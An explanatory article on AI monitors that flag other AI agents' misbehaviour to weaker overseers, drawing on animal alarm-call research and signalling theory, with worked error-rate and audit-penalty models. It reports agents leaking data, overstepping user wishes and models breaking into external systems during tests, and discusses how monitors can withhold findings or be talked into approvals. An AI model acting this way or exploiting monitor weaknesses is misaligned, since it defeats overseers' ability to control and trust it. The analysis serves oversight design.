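# When a weaker overseer can trust one AI system's warnings about another

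## Overseers, monitors and what makes a warning reliable

AI monitoring is the use of one AI system to watch another and warn people when it misbehaves. The practice has grown with AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves, writing and running code, searching files, sending messages and operating other software. One task can last for hours and leave a record too long for anyone to read, so companies pass the record, or a live feed of the agent's actions, to a second AI system meant to raise a warning if the agent leaks data, deletes the wrong files or cheats. People then have to decide how far to believe the warnings, and what to conclude about the many tasks that draw none. Biologists have long studied a similar problem in the alarm calls that animals give when they see a predator, and some of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

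The *overseer* is the person, team or weaker AI system that receives the warnings and decides what to do about them. The *monitored system* is the AI system whose conduct is in question. A *monitor* is an AI system assigned to watch it and report misbehaviour, while a *bystander* is an AI system that sees the misbehaviour in the course of other work. A *flag* is a warning from either a monitor or a bystander. An *audit* is the overseer's own direct check of a case, whether or not it was flagged.

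### In what sense the overseer is weaker

An overseer counts as weaker if it cannot redo the work and its audits sometimes reach the wrong answer. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that an agent can do more than its users can follow and evaluate. The cases they built to test AI monitors also show how an audit can fail. They took working, documented software, changed it so that it no longer did what the documentation described, and kept only the changes that left the existing tests passing. In one illustration, a program that used to score answers by exact match now scores them by similarity of meaning. An overseer who audits the program by running the tests will clear it, because the tests still pass even though the scores measure something else.

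Attention runs out as well. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which the agent asked permission for its commands, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after fifty or more prompts about 5%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on code of their own, so the gap may be smaller where people have something to lose. But ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. (They reject 39% of the plans that Claude puts to them, which suggests that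 people do look harder when the question is bigger and comes less often.)

People can still judge a single case well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can foresee misconduct from the innocent-looking steps that lead up to it. Human annotators scored an average of 0.907 out of 1, against 0.815 for the AI model GPT-5.4. The researchers had first dropped the annotators who did very badly, which raised the human average. Still, careful people did well with one short record and enough time, conditions that an overseer with ten thousand long records does not have.

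The question is now practical because whether work stops or continues can depend on whether an AI system flags it. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default for most individual and team users, so an AI check now approves most commands on those accounts instead of a person. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during tests on which OpenAI's monitors were not running. OpenAI has since connected those monitors to alerts that page staff. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

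### Signals, cues and the two kinds of error

Biologists distinguish *signals*, which are acts or traits that exist because they change what a receiver does, from *cues*, which inform only by accident. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) gives the example of a frog that hears the wingbeats of a hunting bat. The wingbeats are a cue, because the bat flaps in order to fly and the frog just happens to learn that it is near. An alarm call is a signal, and so is a flag that one AI system raises about another.

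Overseers of AI systems also have cues to work with. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for signs that a customer-service agent had quietly failed at its task. Their best single cue was how far the agent's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) lay from those in runs known to have succeeded. Given one failed run and one successful run, this distance ranked the failed one as more suspect about 79% of the time. They also asked a language model whether each run had failed. It answered yes for 99% of the runs, and its stated probabilities ranked them no better than chance. The test was hard for a judge that reads only text, because success depended on the final state of a database, and the model was fairly small.

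A cue can mislead even though honesty isn't at issue, since nobody produced it to persuade anyone. In the same experiment, a long transcript was a decent sign of failure when the agent handled airline bookings, but it was worthless as a sign of failure for retail orders.

A *false alarm* is a flag or alarm call given when there is no danger, whether by mistake or on purpose. A *miss* is real misbehaviour, or a real predator, that draws no warning, for whatever reason. *Reliability* is how closely warnings match the facts, so it depends on the rates of both errors. As Turner and colleagues explain, evidence of danger comes in degrees, so a caller needs a threshold for calling. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires better discrimination, which is the ability to tell danger from noise.

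Test results in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* show this trade-off between false alarms and misses. The classifier's first stage, a fast filter instructed to lean towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from the company's own staff and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter stops. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The set of real oversteps held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine of them, and the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

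### Competence, honesty and relevance

Whether a monitor gives a warning depends on three things, which people tend to conflate when no warning comes and they say the monitor "didn't work". *Competence* is whether the monitor can detect the misbehaviour, *honesty* is whether it reports what it has detected, and *relevance* is whether it warns about the things the overseer cares about.

A monitor can be unreliable because it detects badly, even if it is honest, or because it withholds some of what it detects. An error rate cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose one monitor detects 90 of every 100 bad runs and flags all 90, while another detects all 100 but withholds ten. Both flag 90 runs, so their records look the same. Yet better training in detection would help only the first monitor, and the ten runs the second withholds may not be a random sample and could be the worst. Counting errors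 also cannot establish whether a monitor's incentives give it reason to report honestly.

Relevance is the easiest of the three to overlook. Hornbills react to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which hunt both animals, but ignore their calls for leopards, which seldom hunt hornbills. The leopard calls are accurate and honest but have little relevance to hornbills. Similarly, an AI monitor built to catch data leaks might ignore an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, although, as Sun and colleagues note, dropping them changes which population the analysis describes.

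Relevance also includes how the caller balances the two errors. In the model by Turner and colleagues, a listener gains most from a caller about as vulnerable as itself, because that caller avoids whichever error would harm the listener more. It may make more errors in total than a caller that only tries to be right as often as possible, and still be the better one to listen to.

Real failures do not always fit a single category. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, for instance that a command would overwrite a shared history of code, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. It read "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed change) as permission. This is a failure of competence, but a warning's relevance also depends on judging authorisation correctly, because the overseer wants to hear about dangerous acts that nobody authorised.

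### Ten thousand runs

Suppose an overseer has 10,000 agent runs, each covering one task from start to finish. One per cent contain misbehaviour the overseer would want to know about. The monitor catches 90% of these bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

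Of the 585 flags, 90 are true, or about 15%. The monitor is right about nine bad runs in ten and nineteen good runs in twenty, and still most of its flags are false, because good runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. Psychologists call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

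share of flags that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

By this formula, reducing false alarms raises the share of true flags more than catching more bad runs does. A monitor that caught every bad run would raise the share only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises it to about 65%, because there are then about 50 false flags alongside the 90 true ones. But if only one run in a thousand is bad, the share falls back to 15% even with the 0.5% false-alarm rate.

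A flag that is probably false may still be worth auditing. With 495 false flags and 90 true ones, auditing every flag is worthwhile if catching one bad run is worth more than five and a half times the effort of auditing a false flag, assuming the audits reach the right answer. Catching a leaked password easily meets that condition. Audit capacity is often the harder constraint. An overseer who can audit only 200 of the 585 flagged runs, chosen at random, will see about 31 of the 100 bad runs.

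Monitors that have been measured give similar figures. Naagarajan and Streif expect a quarter of their monitor's flags to be true when 5% of runs fail, and 6% when 1% fail. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace the review, which is sensible advice for the overseer who can do only 200 audits. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, designed to detect the moment when an agent gives in to pressure and leaks information. Of the agent's calls that the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks.

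That experiment also shows that an overseer who mistakes a false-alarm rate per action for a rate per run will greatly underestimate how many runs get a false alarm. The probe had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, but because an episode contains many calls, 59% of episodes drew at least one flag. If the flags had been independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but they cluster in the same episodes. Anthropic's 0.4% is also a rate per action. In a session with 100 checked actions, it would mean roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent.

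Published scores seldom help with this. *F1*, a common summary of a detector's performance, depends on the share of flags that are true, which in turn depends on the share of bad cases in the test. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that test designers set that share far above anything seen in deployment, so F1 is a poor guide to how a monitor will behave there. It proposes fixing the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic at a level based on how many cases people can review. *PreAct-Bench* recalculated the results of seven models as if 8% of cases were bad. Every model either missed more than a quarter of the bad cases or was wrong in more than 30% of its flags. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the bad cases. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags were false. The 8% is the share of human users' requests that are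 malicious, used because no figure was available for misbehaving AI systems. If misbehaviour is rarer than that, a smaller share of the flags will be true.

### The runs without a flag

The absence of a flag is also evidence, and its strength depends on the monitor. In the example, 9,415 runs are not flagged and ten of them are bad, which is about 0.1%. Before monitoring, each run had a 1% chance of being bad, so the absence of a flag cuts the risk about tenfold. If the monitor never flagged anything, 1% of the unflagged runs would be bad, so the risk would be unchanged. If it caught one bad run in ten, the share would be only slightly lower, at about 0.95%.

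An overseer looking at a single unflagged run cannot tell which of these monitors it has. Over many runs, false alarms help somewhat. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of good runs should produce about 500 flags in 10,000 runs even if every agent behaves perfectly, so no flags at all would mean that something had broken or changed. This check doesn't work when the false-alarm rate is very low, because a working monitor might also go a week without flagging anything.

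So the reassuring 0.1% depends on knowing the miss rate, which is harder to learn than the false-alarm rate because misses, unlike false alarms, leave no flag for someone to audit. The trade publication IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI, which monitors its internal coding agents, has acknowledged that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much its monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic.

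Judging monitors by overall accuracy makes this worse. Turner and colleagues define reliability as the share of all decisions that are correct, counting both calls when a predator is present and silences when none is. By that measure, the monitor in the example scores about 95%, from 90 true flags and 9,405 correct silences, while the monitor that never reports scores 99%. The definition is sound, and they note that what a listener gains also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. But when bad runs are rare, an overseer who chose monitors by total accuracy would pick the useless one, so the two error rates have to be considered separately.

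### Consistent callers and reliable calls

Do animals distinguish between them? In *Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls*, Meise, Franks and Bro-Jørgensen (2018) studied a version of this question in twelve species of grazing animals in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, where gazelles, zebras, topi and other species feed together and react to one another's alarms.

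First they needed to know what each species' alarm is worth. In 649 simulations they showed groups of animals a life-sized photograph of a lion, hyena, leopard, cheetah or jackal, or of a harmless reedbuck as a control, and noted whether any animal called within five minutes of the first one spotting it. From the results they worked out two scores for every pairing of a calling species with a listening species. The *consistency of the caller* is how dependably it calls when the listener's predators are about, with more weight for predators that are common and that often take the listener. A consistent caller has few misses. The *reliability of a single call* is how likely a given call is to concern a predator that threatens the listener. A species with reliable calls raises few false alarms, from the listener's point of view. In the example of the 10,000 runs, the monitor's consistency is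 90% and the reliability of a single flag is 15%. (Meise and colleagues use "reliability" more narrowly than the sense given earlier, which takes in both errors.)

Then they played recorded alarm calls from eleven of the species to calmly feeding animals, with a dove's ordinary call as the control, and filmed the reactions to 2,433 playbacks. Animals raised their heads more often after calls from more consistent species. The reliability of the call had no separate effect on any of the six measures of reaction, which included whether the animals responded at all and how long they took to resume feeding.

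The data only weakly support the conclusion that listeners tolerate false alarms but discount callers that miss predators. A caller's consistency affected only one of six reactions, the number of times an animal raised its head, and made no difference to whether the animal responded at all. Animals also responded more to callers of about their own size, which tend to share their predators, so similarity in size may already account for some of what makes a call reliable. The paper also offers another explanation for the effect of consistency, that a species is easier to learn from if it calls every time a predator appears. The study therefore doesn't justify ignoring false alarms from AI monitors, especially since an audit can take an engineer an afternoon, while a zebra loses only a few seconds of grazing when it raises its head. Scoring false alarms and misses separately does carry over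 to AI monitors, because a caller can do well on one and badly on the other.

The listeners also responded more readily to calls that sounded like their own species' alarm, regardless of how informative the calls were.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

Research on alarm calls is useful here because the interests of callers and listeners only partly coincide. A gazelle calls for its own reasons, and a zebra that hears it has to choose between feeding and fleeing, often without having seen a predator. The zebra loses feeding time if it flees from a false alarm and may be killed if it ignores a real one. An overseer that receives a flag from an AI monitor faces much the same choice, and cannot assume that training gave the monitor the same goals as the overseer. Biologists have counted callers' errors and recorded listeners' reactions in the wild, where mistakes do real harm, and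 have worked out mathematically when a listener does better to respond than to ignore a call. Researchers have only begun to collect evidence of that kind on AI monitors.

The main limit of the comparison is that different processes shape animals and monitors. Natural selection shaped what animals want through survival and reproduction, so a biologist who sees a puzzling call can ask what the caller stands to gain from it. Training shapes a monitor over a much shorter time, towards whatever the developer chose to reward, and may produce tendencies the developer did not intend. A finding about gazelles can therefore show which problems a warning system has to solve, but it is poor evidence of how a particular monitor will behave.

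The same difference gives the overseer powers that no listening animal has. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the listener cannot influence the caller and can only heed or ignore its calls. An overseer, or the developer acting for it, can choose the monitor's threshold, reward or penalise its flags, and decide what the monitor sees. For example, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the record before its classifier reads it, leaving the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something dangerous.

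## What keeps a signal honest

An overseer can reward and penalise a monitor's flags, but this helps only if the incentives favour honest ones. Biologists and economists have studied the general form of this problem since the 1970s. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, for instance that a hawk is near, and sends a signal. The receiver then acts on the signal in a way that affects them both. If receivers respond to a signal, any sender that would gain from the response has a reason to send it, true or not. If all senders sent it whether or not it was true, it would carry no information and receivers would do better to ignore it. Honest signalling can last only where something keeps senders from exploiting the response.

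Theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be useful without being perfectly honest. In *Honest Signaling*, Hurd (2010) imagines a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit. People still accept the bills but value them at $19. Similarly, receivers can keep responding to a signal that some senders abuse, as birds do with alarm calls, if enough of the signals are true.

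### Shared interests and cheap talk

If sender and receiver rank the possible outcomes in the same order, the sender has nothing to gain by misleading, so honesty needs no enforcement. Even *cheap talk* can work, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing to send, that commit nobody to anything and that nobody can verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two assumptions economists have sometimes made, that such talk generally lets people coordinate well and that nobody should ever believe it. The two sides do need a shared code. Without one, the sender may give the same message whatever has happened while the receiver ignores it, and neither has a reason to change if the other doesn't.

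In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender and a receiver whose interests differ. The sender observes a quantity, such as how serious a problem is, and the receiver chooses how strongly to react. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the quantity falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when their preferences are more alike, because the signals then convey more.

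A small example shows why exact reports fail. Suppose the severity of an incident is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer wants its response to equal the severity, while the monitor wants a response 0.1 stronger. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from the response it wants. If the overseer believed exact figures, the monitor would add 0.1 to each. If the overseer then subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the monitor would add 0.2, and so on.

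The monitor can credibly report whether the severity is above or below 0.3. The overseer responds at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". When the severity is 0.3, the monitor would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At lower severities it prefers the milder response and at higher ones the stronger, so it has no reason to misreport. With a gap of 0.1 between the responses the two sides want, three credible categories are impossible. Once the gap reaches 0.25, even two categories are impossible, and the reports convey no information.

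So fine gradings of severity become untrustworthy with only a small difference in aims, well before the basic distinction between minor and serious does. This calculation assumes that the receiver knows how far the sender's aims differ from its own. But an overseer seldom knows what aims training has given a monitor, so it cannot work out how many of the monitor's categories to believe.

### Signals that are impossible to fake

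A physical constraint can keep a signal honest even between enemies. A large toad croaks more deeply than a small one because of the physics of sound production, so a rival that hears a deep croak learns something about the toad's size. Biologists call such a signal an *index*.

Strict indices, signals that cannot be faked, are probably rare. *Honest signalling made simple* (Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues) discusses the roar of the red deer, which is deeper in stags with longer necks, and these tend to be bigger and better fighters. A stag could in principle grow a longer neck without fighting any better. It probably doesn't because the neck would harm it too much in other ways, so deception is costly rather than impossible. On the paper's account, only signals that directly display the quality in question are unfakeable. A bird that performs an intricate dance proves that it is agile,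 but not that it is good at finding food, even if agile birds usually are.

The same test applies to flags. A monitor can write "this agent leaked a password" as easily when it is false as when it is true. A flag that points to the line in a log where the password left the system is closer to an index, if the overseer can read the log and the monitor could not have altered it. Economists have a separate theory for information of this kind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that the theory assumes senders can withhold what they know but cannot lie about it.

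*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which an AI adviser never states a falsehood, but what it withholds makes its advice worthless. A user is deciding whether to buy a product with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The product is worth 2 to the user if both are good and −1 otherwise, while the safe alternative is worth 0. The adviser can reveal one feature and is rewarded for how useful the information appears at that moment. News of a good feature appears useful because, taken at face value, it makes the product worth buying, so the adviser reports a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns only that the features are not both bad. The product is then worth 2 with probability one third and −1 with probability two thirds, which averages 0, so the user is no better off than without the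 advice.

A monitor rewarded for how convincing its flags look could treat a long log the same way, reporting the suspicious line and leaving out the line that explains it, and every statement in the flag would still pass a check.

### The handicap principle

The best-known explanation of honest signals is the *handicap principle*, which holds that signals are reliable because they burden the signaler. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed it in 1975 to explain displays such as the peacock's train, which seem to make survival harder. In his view, a peacock that survives with such a train proves its quality, much as people prove they are rich by wasting money. Zahavi later extended the idea to all signals and held that the waste itself makes them credible.

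Many theorists were sceptical until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) describe his main example in *A general signalling theory*. In it, a male's fitness is his reproductive success multiplied by his chance of survival, which is *q* to the power *n*, where *q* is his quality, between 0 and 1, and *n* is the strength of his display. If a male with a quality of 0.9 raises his display from 1 to 2, his chance of survival falls from 90% to 81%. For a male with a quality of 0.5, it falls from 50% to 25%. If the females' stronger response increases each male's reproductive success by half, the better male's fitness rises by 35%, while the poorer male's falls by 25%. Only the better male gains from the stronger display, so females can trust it as a sign of quality.

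Field observations seemed to fit the handicap principle. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) cites a study of Thomson's gazelles, which leap high into the air when wild dogs are near. The dogs more often chased gazelles that leapt less, and among the gazelles they chased, those that leapt more intensively were more likely to escape. The principle also offers an explanation for why so many animal signals are extravagant when modest ones would be easier to produce.

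### Why honest signals need not be wasteful

The gazelles' signal is both honest and strenuous, but this doesn't show that it is honest *because* it is strenuous. Számadó and colleagues argue that supporters of the handicap principle have confused these two claims for decades, and that Grafen misread his own model. In the example above, the poorer male holds back because a stronger display would lose him more than it gained. That comparison doesn't depend on how much the better male loses by his own display.

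Számadó and colleagues propose *signalling trade-off theory* instead. They argue that when interests conflict, signals are honest if senders in different conditions face different trade-offs, so that each does best with a different signal. Deception has to leave a would-be deceiver worse off than honesty would. The act of sending an honest signal can harm the sender, have no effect on it or even benefit it.

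Paper wasps show how a signal can be honest even when it takes almost no resources to produce. As Chisausky and colleagues describe, a wasp's facial markings indicate how well it fights, and the markings probably take very few resources to grow. But other wasps are much more aggressive toward a wasp that has a strong fighter's face and fights poorly than toward one whose markings are accurate.

The difference between senders can also be in how much they gain. If begging attracts predators, it may be equally dangerous for every nestling in the nest, but food is worth more to a hungry nestling than to a full one. The hungry nestling therefore gains from begging harder, while a full one would take the same risk for a smaller benefit.

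An experiment published in 2022, which Számadó and colleagues describe, separated the two explanations. Some people played receivers and others played senders, whom the experimenters randomly made high or low quality. A sender requested a resource with a strong or weak signal, and the receiver granted or refused it. In different versions, high-quality senders paid to send the strong signal, sent it free or earned money by sending it. The experimenters separately varied whether switching to the strong signal cost senders nothing, cost them all the same, or cost low-quality senders more. Signals were honest whenever low-quality senders faced the worse trade-off, even when high-quality senders earned money by sending the strong signal. Costly signals without that difference were not honest. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, the result shows how people respond to such incentives, not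 how common the incentives are in nature.

Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should drop the handicap principle entirely, because decades of research have produced no unambiguous evidence for it. Studies of its favourite examples, including the peacock's train and the begging of nestlings, failed to support its predictions. Chisausky and colleagues agree that the principle is false as a general law, but they defend a narrower *handicap hypothesis*, that some signals are kept honest by a loss of fitness that honest senders really do suffer. How much honest senders lose depends on how the loss rises as the signal gets stronger. If it jumps at the point where the signal would become a lie, they lose almost nothing. If it rises smoothly, as in Grafen's example, they lose a good deal. On this view, signals range between these two extremes, and only fieldwork can establish where most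 animal signals lie.

They also dispute a claim that several theorists, including Számadó, have made in various forms, that honest signallers must gain more from signalling relative to the harm it does them. Each cry may harm a starving nestling more than a well-fed one, because it has less energy, and the starving nestling may gain less relative to that harm. It can still benefit from crying harder, because it needs the food much more. Honesty requires only that the best signal differs between senders whom the receiver wants to tell apart.

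Both sides hold that senders stay honest because they would lose by deceiving. Much of their remaining disagreement is about terminology and how often honest animals give up a lot to signal. Számadó and colleagues expect to find trade-offs in every honest communication system, but they define a trade-off so broadly that it is hard to imagine a counterexample. Their more specific claim, that what honest senders give up does not explain their honesty, is easier to test, and the 2022 experiment supports it.

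This means an overseer should not aim to make every flag burdensome to raise. A flag is what Hurd calls a *conventional signal*, one whose meaning could be swapped with another's. For example, a raised thumb might have been an insult and a raised middle finger a compliment. In theoretical models, such signals can be honest if receivers react in ways that harm bluffers. But according to Hurd, adding an arbitrary burden to a conventional signal does not make it more resistant to dishonest use.

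### The watchful babbler

Alarm calls carry a cost because a bird that calls gives away its position. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2001), in *Alarm calls as costly signals of antipredator vigilance*, asked when that cost could keep the calls honest. Their *watchful babbler game* has only two players, a bird and a predator such as a hawk, so the call is received by the hawk rather than by flock mates. The bird's call tells the hawk that it has lost the advantage of surprise and would do better to hunt elsewhere. The idea came from Zahavi's observations of babblers, which gather at the top of a tree and keep barking at a raptor long after the whole flock knows about it.

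Chance first determines whether a hawk is there. The bird glimpses something, which may be a hawk, a heron or a shadow, and decides whether to call. Calling lowers its chance of survival by a fraction *c*, even if there is no hawk, because the noise may attract other predators. If a hawk is there, it notices whether the bird called and decides whether to chase. A chase lowers the hawk's payoff by *k* and succeeds with probability *t*, and catching the bird adds 1.

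| | Bird's payoff | Hawk's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bird calls, hawk chases | (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*) | *t* − *k* |
| Bird calls, hawk leaves | 1 − *c* | 0 |
| Bird is silent, hawk chases | 1 − *t* | *t* − *k* |
| Bird is silent, hawk leaves | 1 | 0 |
| No hawk, bird calls | 1 − *c* | none |
| No hawk, bird is silent | 1 | none |

In an honest equilibrium, the hawk chases only silent birds. A bird should then call if the danger of staying silent exceeds *c*. That danger is the probability that a hawk is there multiplied by the probability that the hawk would catch the bird. The equilibrium also requires callers to be too hard to catch to be worth chasing, and silent birds to be easy enough.

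Bergstrom and Lachmann derive two conditions from this. More worried birds must be more likely to have a hawk nearby, and birds that sense danger must be harder to catch than birds that don't. Together, these conditions require the birds that feel most at risk to be the ones that would most easily escape. That is possible, despite seeming contradictory, because a bird doesn't know whether a hawk is there.

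Suppose one bird has had a good look and is 90% sure there is a hawk. If there is, the hawk would catch it 20% of the time, so its danger is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A second bird has seen only a flicker and puts the chance of a hawk at 10%, but a hawk would catch it 60% of the time, so its danger is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If calling carries a penalty of 0.1, only the first bird calls. If a chase carries a penalty of 0.4 for the hawk, it chases only the second. If calling carried no penalty, both birds would call, because every bird would like to seem alert, and the hawk would learn nothing from the calls.

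In the game, birds call more readily where predators are common. If hawks are frequent enough that a flicker means a 30% chance of one, the second bird's danger rises to 0.18, which makes calling worthwhile for it too. When predators are rare, only birds with strong evidence call. But if too many half-aware birds call, hawks once again gain by chasing callers, so where predators are common, calls must demand more of the caller to keep the same standard of evidence. When chases demand a lot of the hawk, it is more easily deterred, and less demanding calls can work.

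A less obvious prediction is that the bird that knows most, having spotted the hawk very early, should slip away without calling because it could almost certainly escape. Its danger might be only 0.05. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that theories in which animals call to warn their relatives do not predict this silence, so observing it would be evidence that the calls are meant for predators. The paper is purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that most real encounters involve other animals too.

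The game is a poor model of a warning to an overseer because the receiver is the hawk. The closest equivalent among AI systems would be a monitor that told the monitored system it had noticed something, in order to deter it. The reason the call is honest still carries over, though. A bird that calls without good evidence runs a risk that outweighs the likely benefit. That risk comes from the babbler's surroundings, where a call can expose it to a second hawk. A monitor that writes a false flag faces no such danger, so someone has to create a penalty for it.

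### When effort becomes cheap

Among people, the effort a signal takes often helps keep it honest. A thoughtful apology or a detailed reference is persuasive partly because someone who did not mean it would seldom take the trouble. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI weakens such signals by reducing the mental effort they require. They cite an experiment in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar made no difference.

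How well a signal still works depends on whose effort AI reduces. If a task used to be easy for some people and hard for others, and AI makes it equally easy for all, doing it no longer distinguishes them. If AI halves the effort for everyone, some difference remains, so the signal still partly works. This agrees with the trade-off account, in which the difference between senders matters rather than the total effort.

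Immorlica and colleagues calculate the damage when a strong recommendation letter takes the same effort whether or not the student deserves it. In their example, a professor writes a letter for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and an employer reads it and decides whether to hire. The effort of writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while a weak letter takes no effort. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

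In the equilibrium where letters matter, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones, and the employer acts on two thirds of the strong letters. Each side's choice leaves the other indifferent. Two thirds of strong letters describe strong students, so the employer gains 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 on average by hiring on one. The professor gains 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average from a strong letter for a typical student, which equals what the professor loses by writing it.

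AI then reduces the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. If the employer kept hiring at the old rate, the professor would write strong letters for everybody. To remove that incentive, the employer must act on only one strong letter in six, so that the professor's expected benefit from writing one for a typical student, 6 × 1/6 = 1, only equals the effort. The letters are as accurate as before, but they get strong students far fewer jobs. The professor's average gain also falls, from 4/3 to 1/3, because writing a strong letter no longer proves much.

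A higher cost would have been better for the professor, the employer and the strong students. If a strong letter cost the professor 7, it would never be worth writing one for a typical student, because getting that student a job is worth only 6 to the professor. The employer could then act on every strong letter. Only typical students would lose, because the employer would never hire them.

An AI monitor can write a long, carefully argued flag with very little effort, whether or not it has examined the evidence. An overseer therefore can't treat length and polish as signs of diligence, though it reasonably might with a human investigator's report, which takes more effort to write.

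### Audits and penalties

An overseer can provide the missing deterrent by auditing some flags and penalising those it judges false. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers and assumes, for simplicity, that the monitor always knows whether a run is bad.

The monitor receives a net reward *R* for a flag. The overseer audits the flag with probability *a* and imposes a penalty *L* on the monitor if it judges the flag false. The overseer judges an audited flag false with probability *d* if it really is false and *e* if it is true. (In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, *d* instead meant the share of bad runs that the monitor caught.) If the monitor stays silent about a bad run, the overseer finds out with probability *s* and imposes a penalty *M*, so the expected penalty for a miss is *sM*.

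The monitor has no reason to flag a good run if the expected penalty exceeds the reward, which means *adL* > *R*. It has reason to flag a bad run if doing so beats silence, which means *R* − *aeL* > −*sM*. Honesty therefore requires

*R* / (*ad*) < *L* < (*R* + *sM*) / (*ae*).

The penalty must be high enough to deter false flags but low enough not to deter true ones, which the overseer will sometimes punish by mistake. Suppose the reward is 1, the overseer audits one flag in ten, and it never discovers misses, so *sM* is 0. If its audits reject 60% of false flags and 20% of true ones, the penalty must lie between about 17 and 50. The table shows how this range changes with the quality of the audits.

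| Overseer's audits | *d* | *e* | *sM* | Penalties that keep the monitor honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0 | Anything above 10 |
| Often right | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | About 17 to 50 |
| Slightly informative | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 to 25 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Uninformative, but some misses come to light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 to 30 |

If *d* equals *e* and the overseer never discovers misses, no penalty can deter false flags without deterring true ones equally. Bonuses for flags that pass an audit also fail, because true and false flags would earn them equally often.

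The highest workable penalty divided by the lowest is (*d*/*e*)(1 + *sM*/*R*), which does not include the audit rate *a*. An overseer that audits only one flag in a thousand can therefore compensate with a penalty a hundred times larger, between about 1,700 and 5,000, if it has the means to impose one. The overseer's weakness matters because no penalty compensates for audits that cannot tell true flags from false. The altered programs that Sun and colleagues built, which still pass their tests, show how easily an audit can fail in this way. An overseer that audits flags about these programs by running the tests will reject every flag, true or false, so *d* and *e* are both 1.

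Mistaken audits also penalize honest monitors. With perfect audits, an honest monitor never incurs a penalty, like an honest wasp. If audits reject 20% of true flags and the penalty is 25, it loses half of its reward on average. This loss does not help deter false flags, because deterrence depends on what happens when a flag is false.

The scheme can still work if the overseer discovers misses, as the last row of the table shows, because the monitor then gains more from flagging a bad run than a good one, just as a hungry nestling gains more from begging than a well-fed one. But this helps only if the overseer penalises silence about bad runs more often than silence about good ones. An overseer with poor audits of flags may manage this if it learns of misses through the damage they do, such as a deleted database, but it will not if it looks for misses using the same uninformative audits.

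Real monitors are often unsure, and then the penalty determines how much evidence they need before flagging. If misses cost nothing, a monitor gains from flagging when its estimate of the probability that the run is bad exceeds

(*d* − *R*/(*aL*)) / (*d* − *e*).

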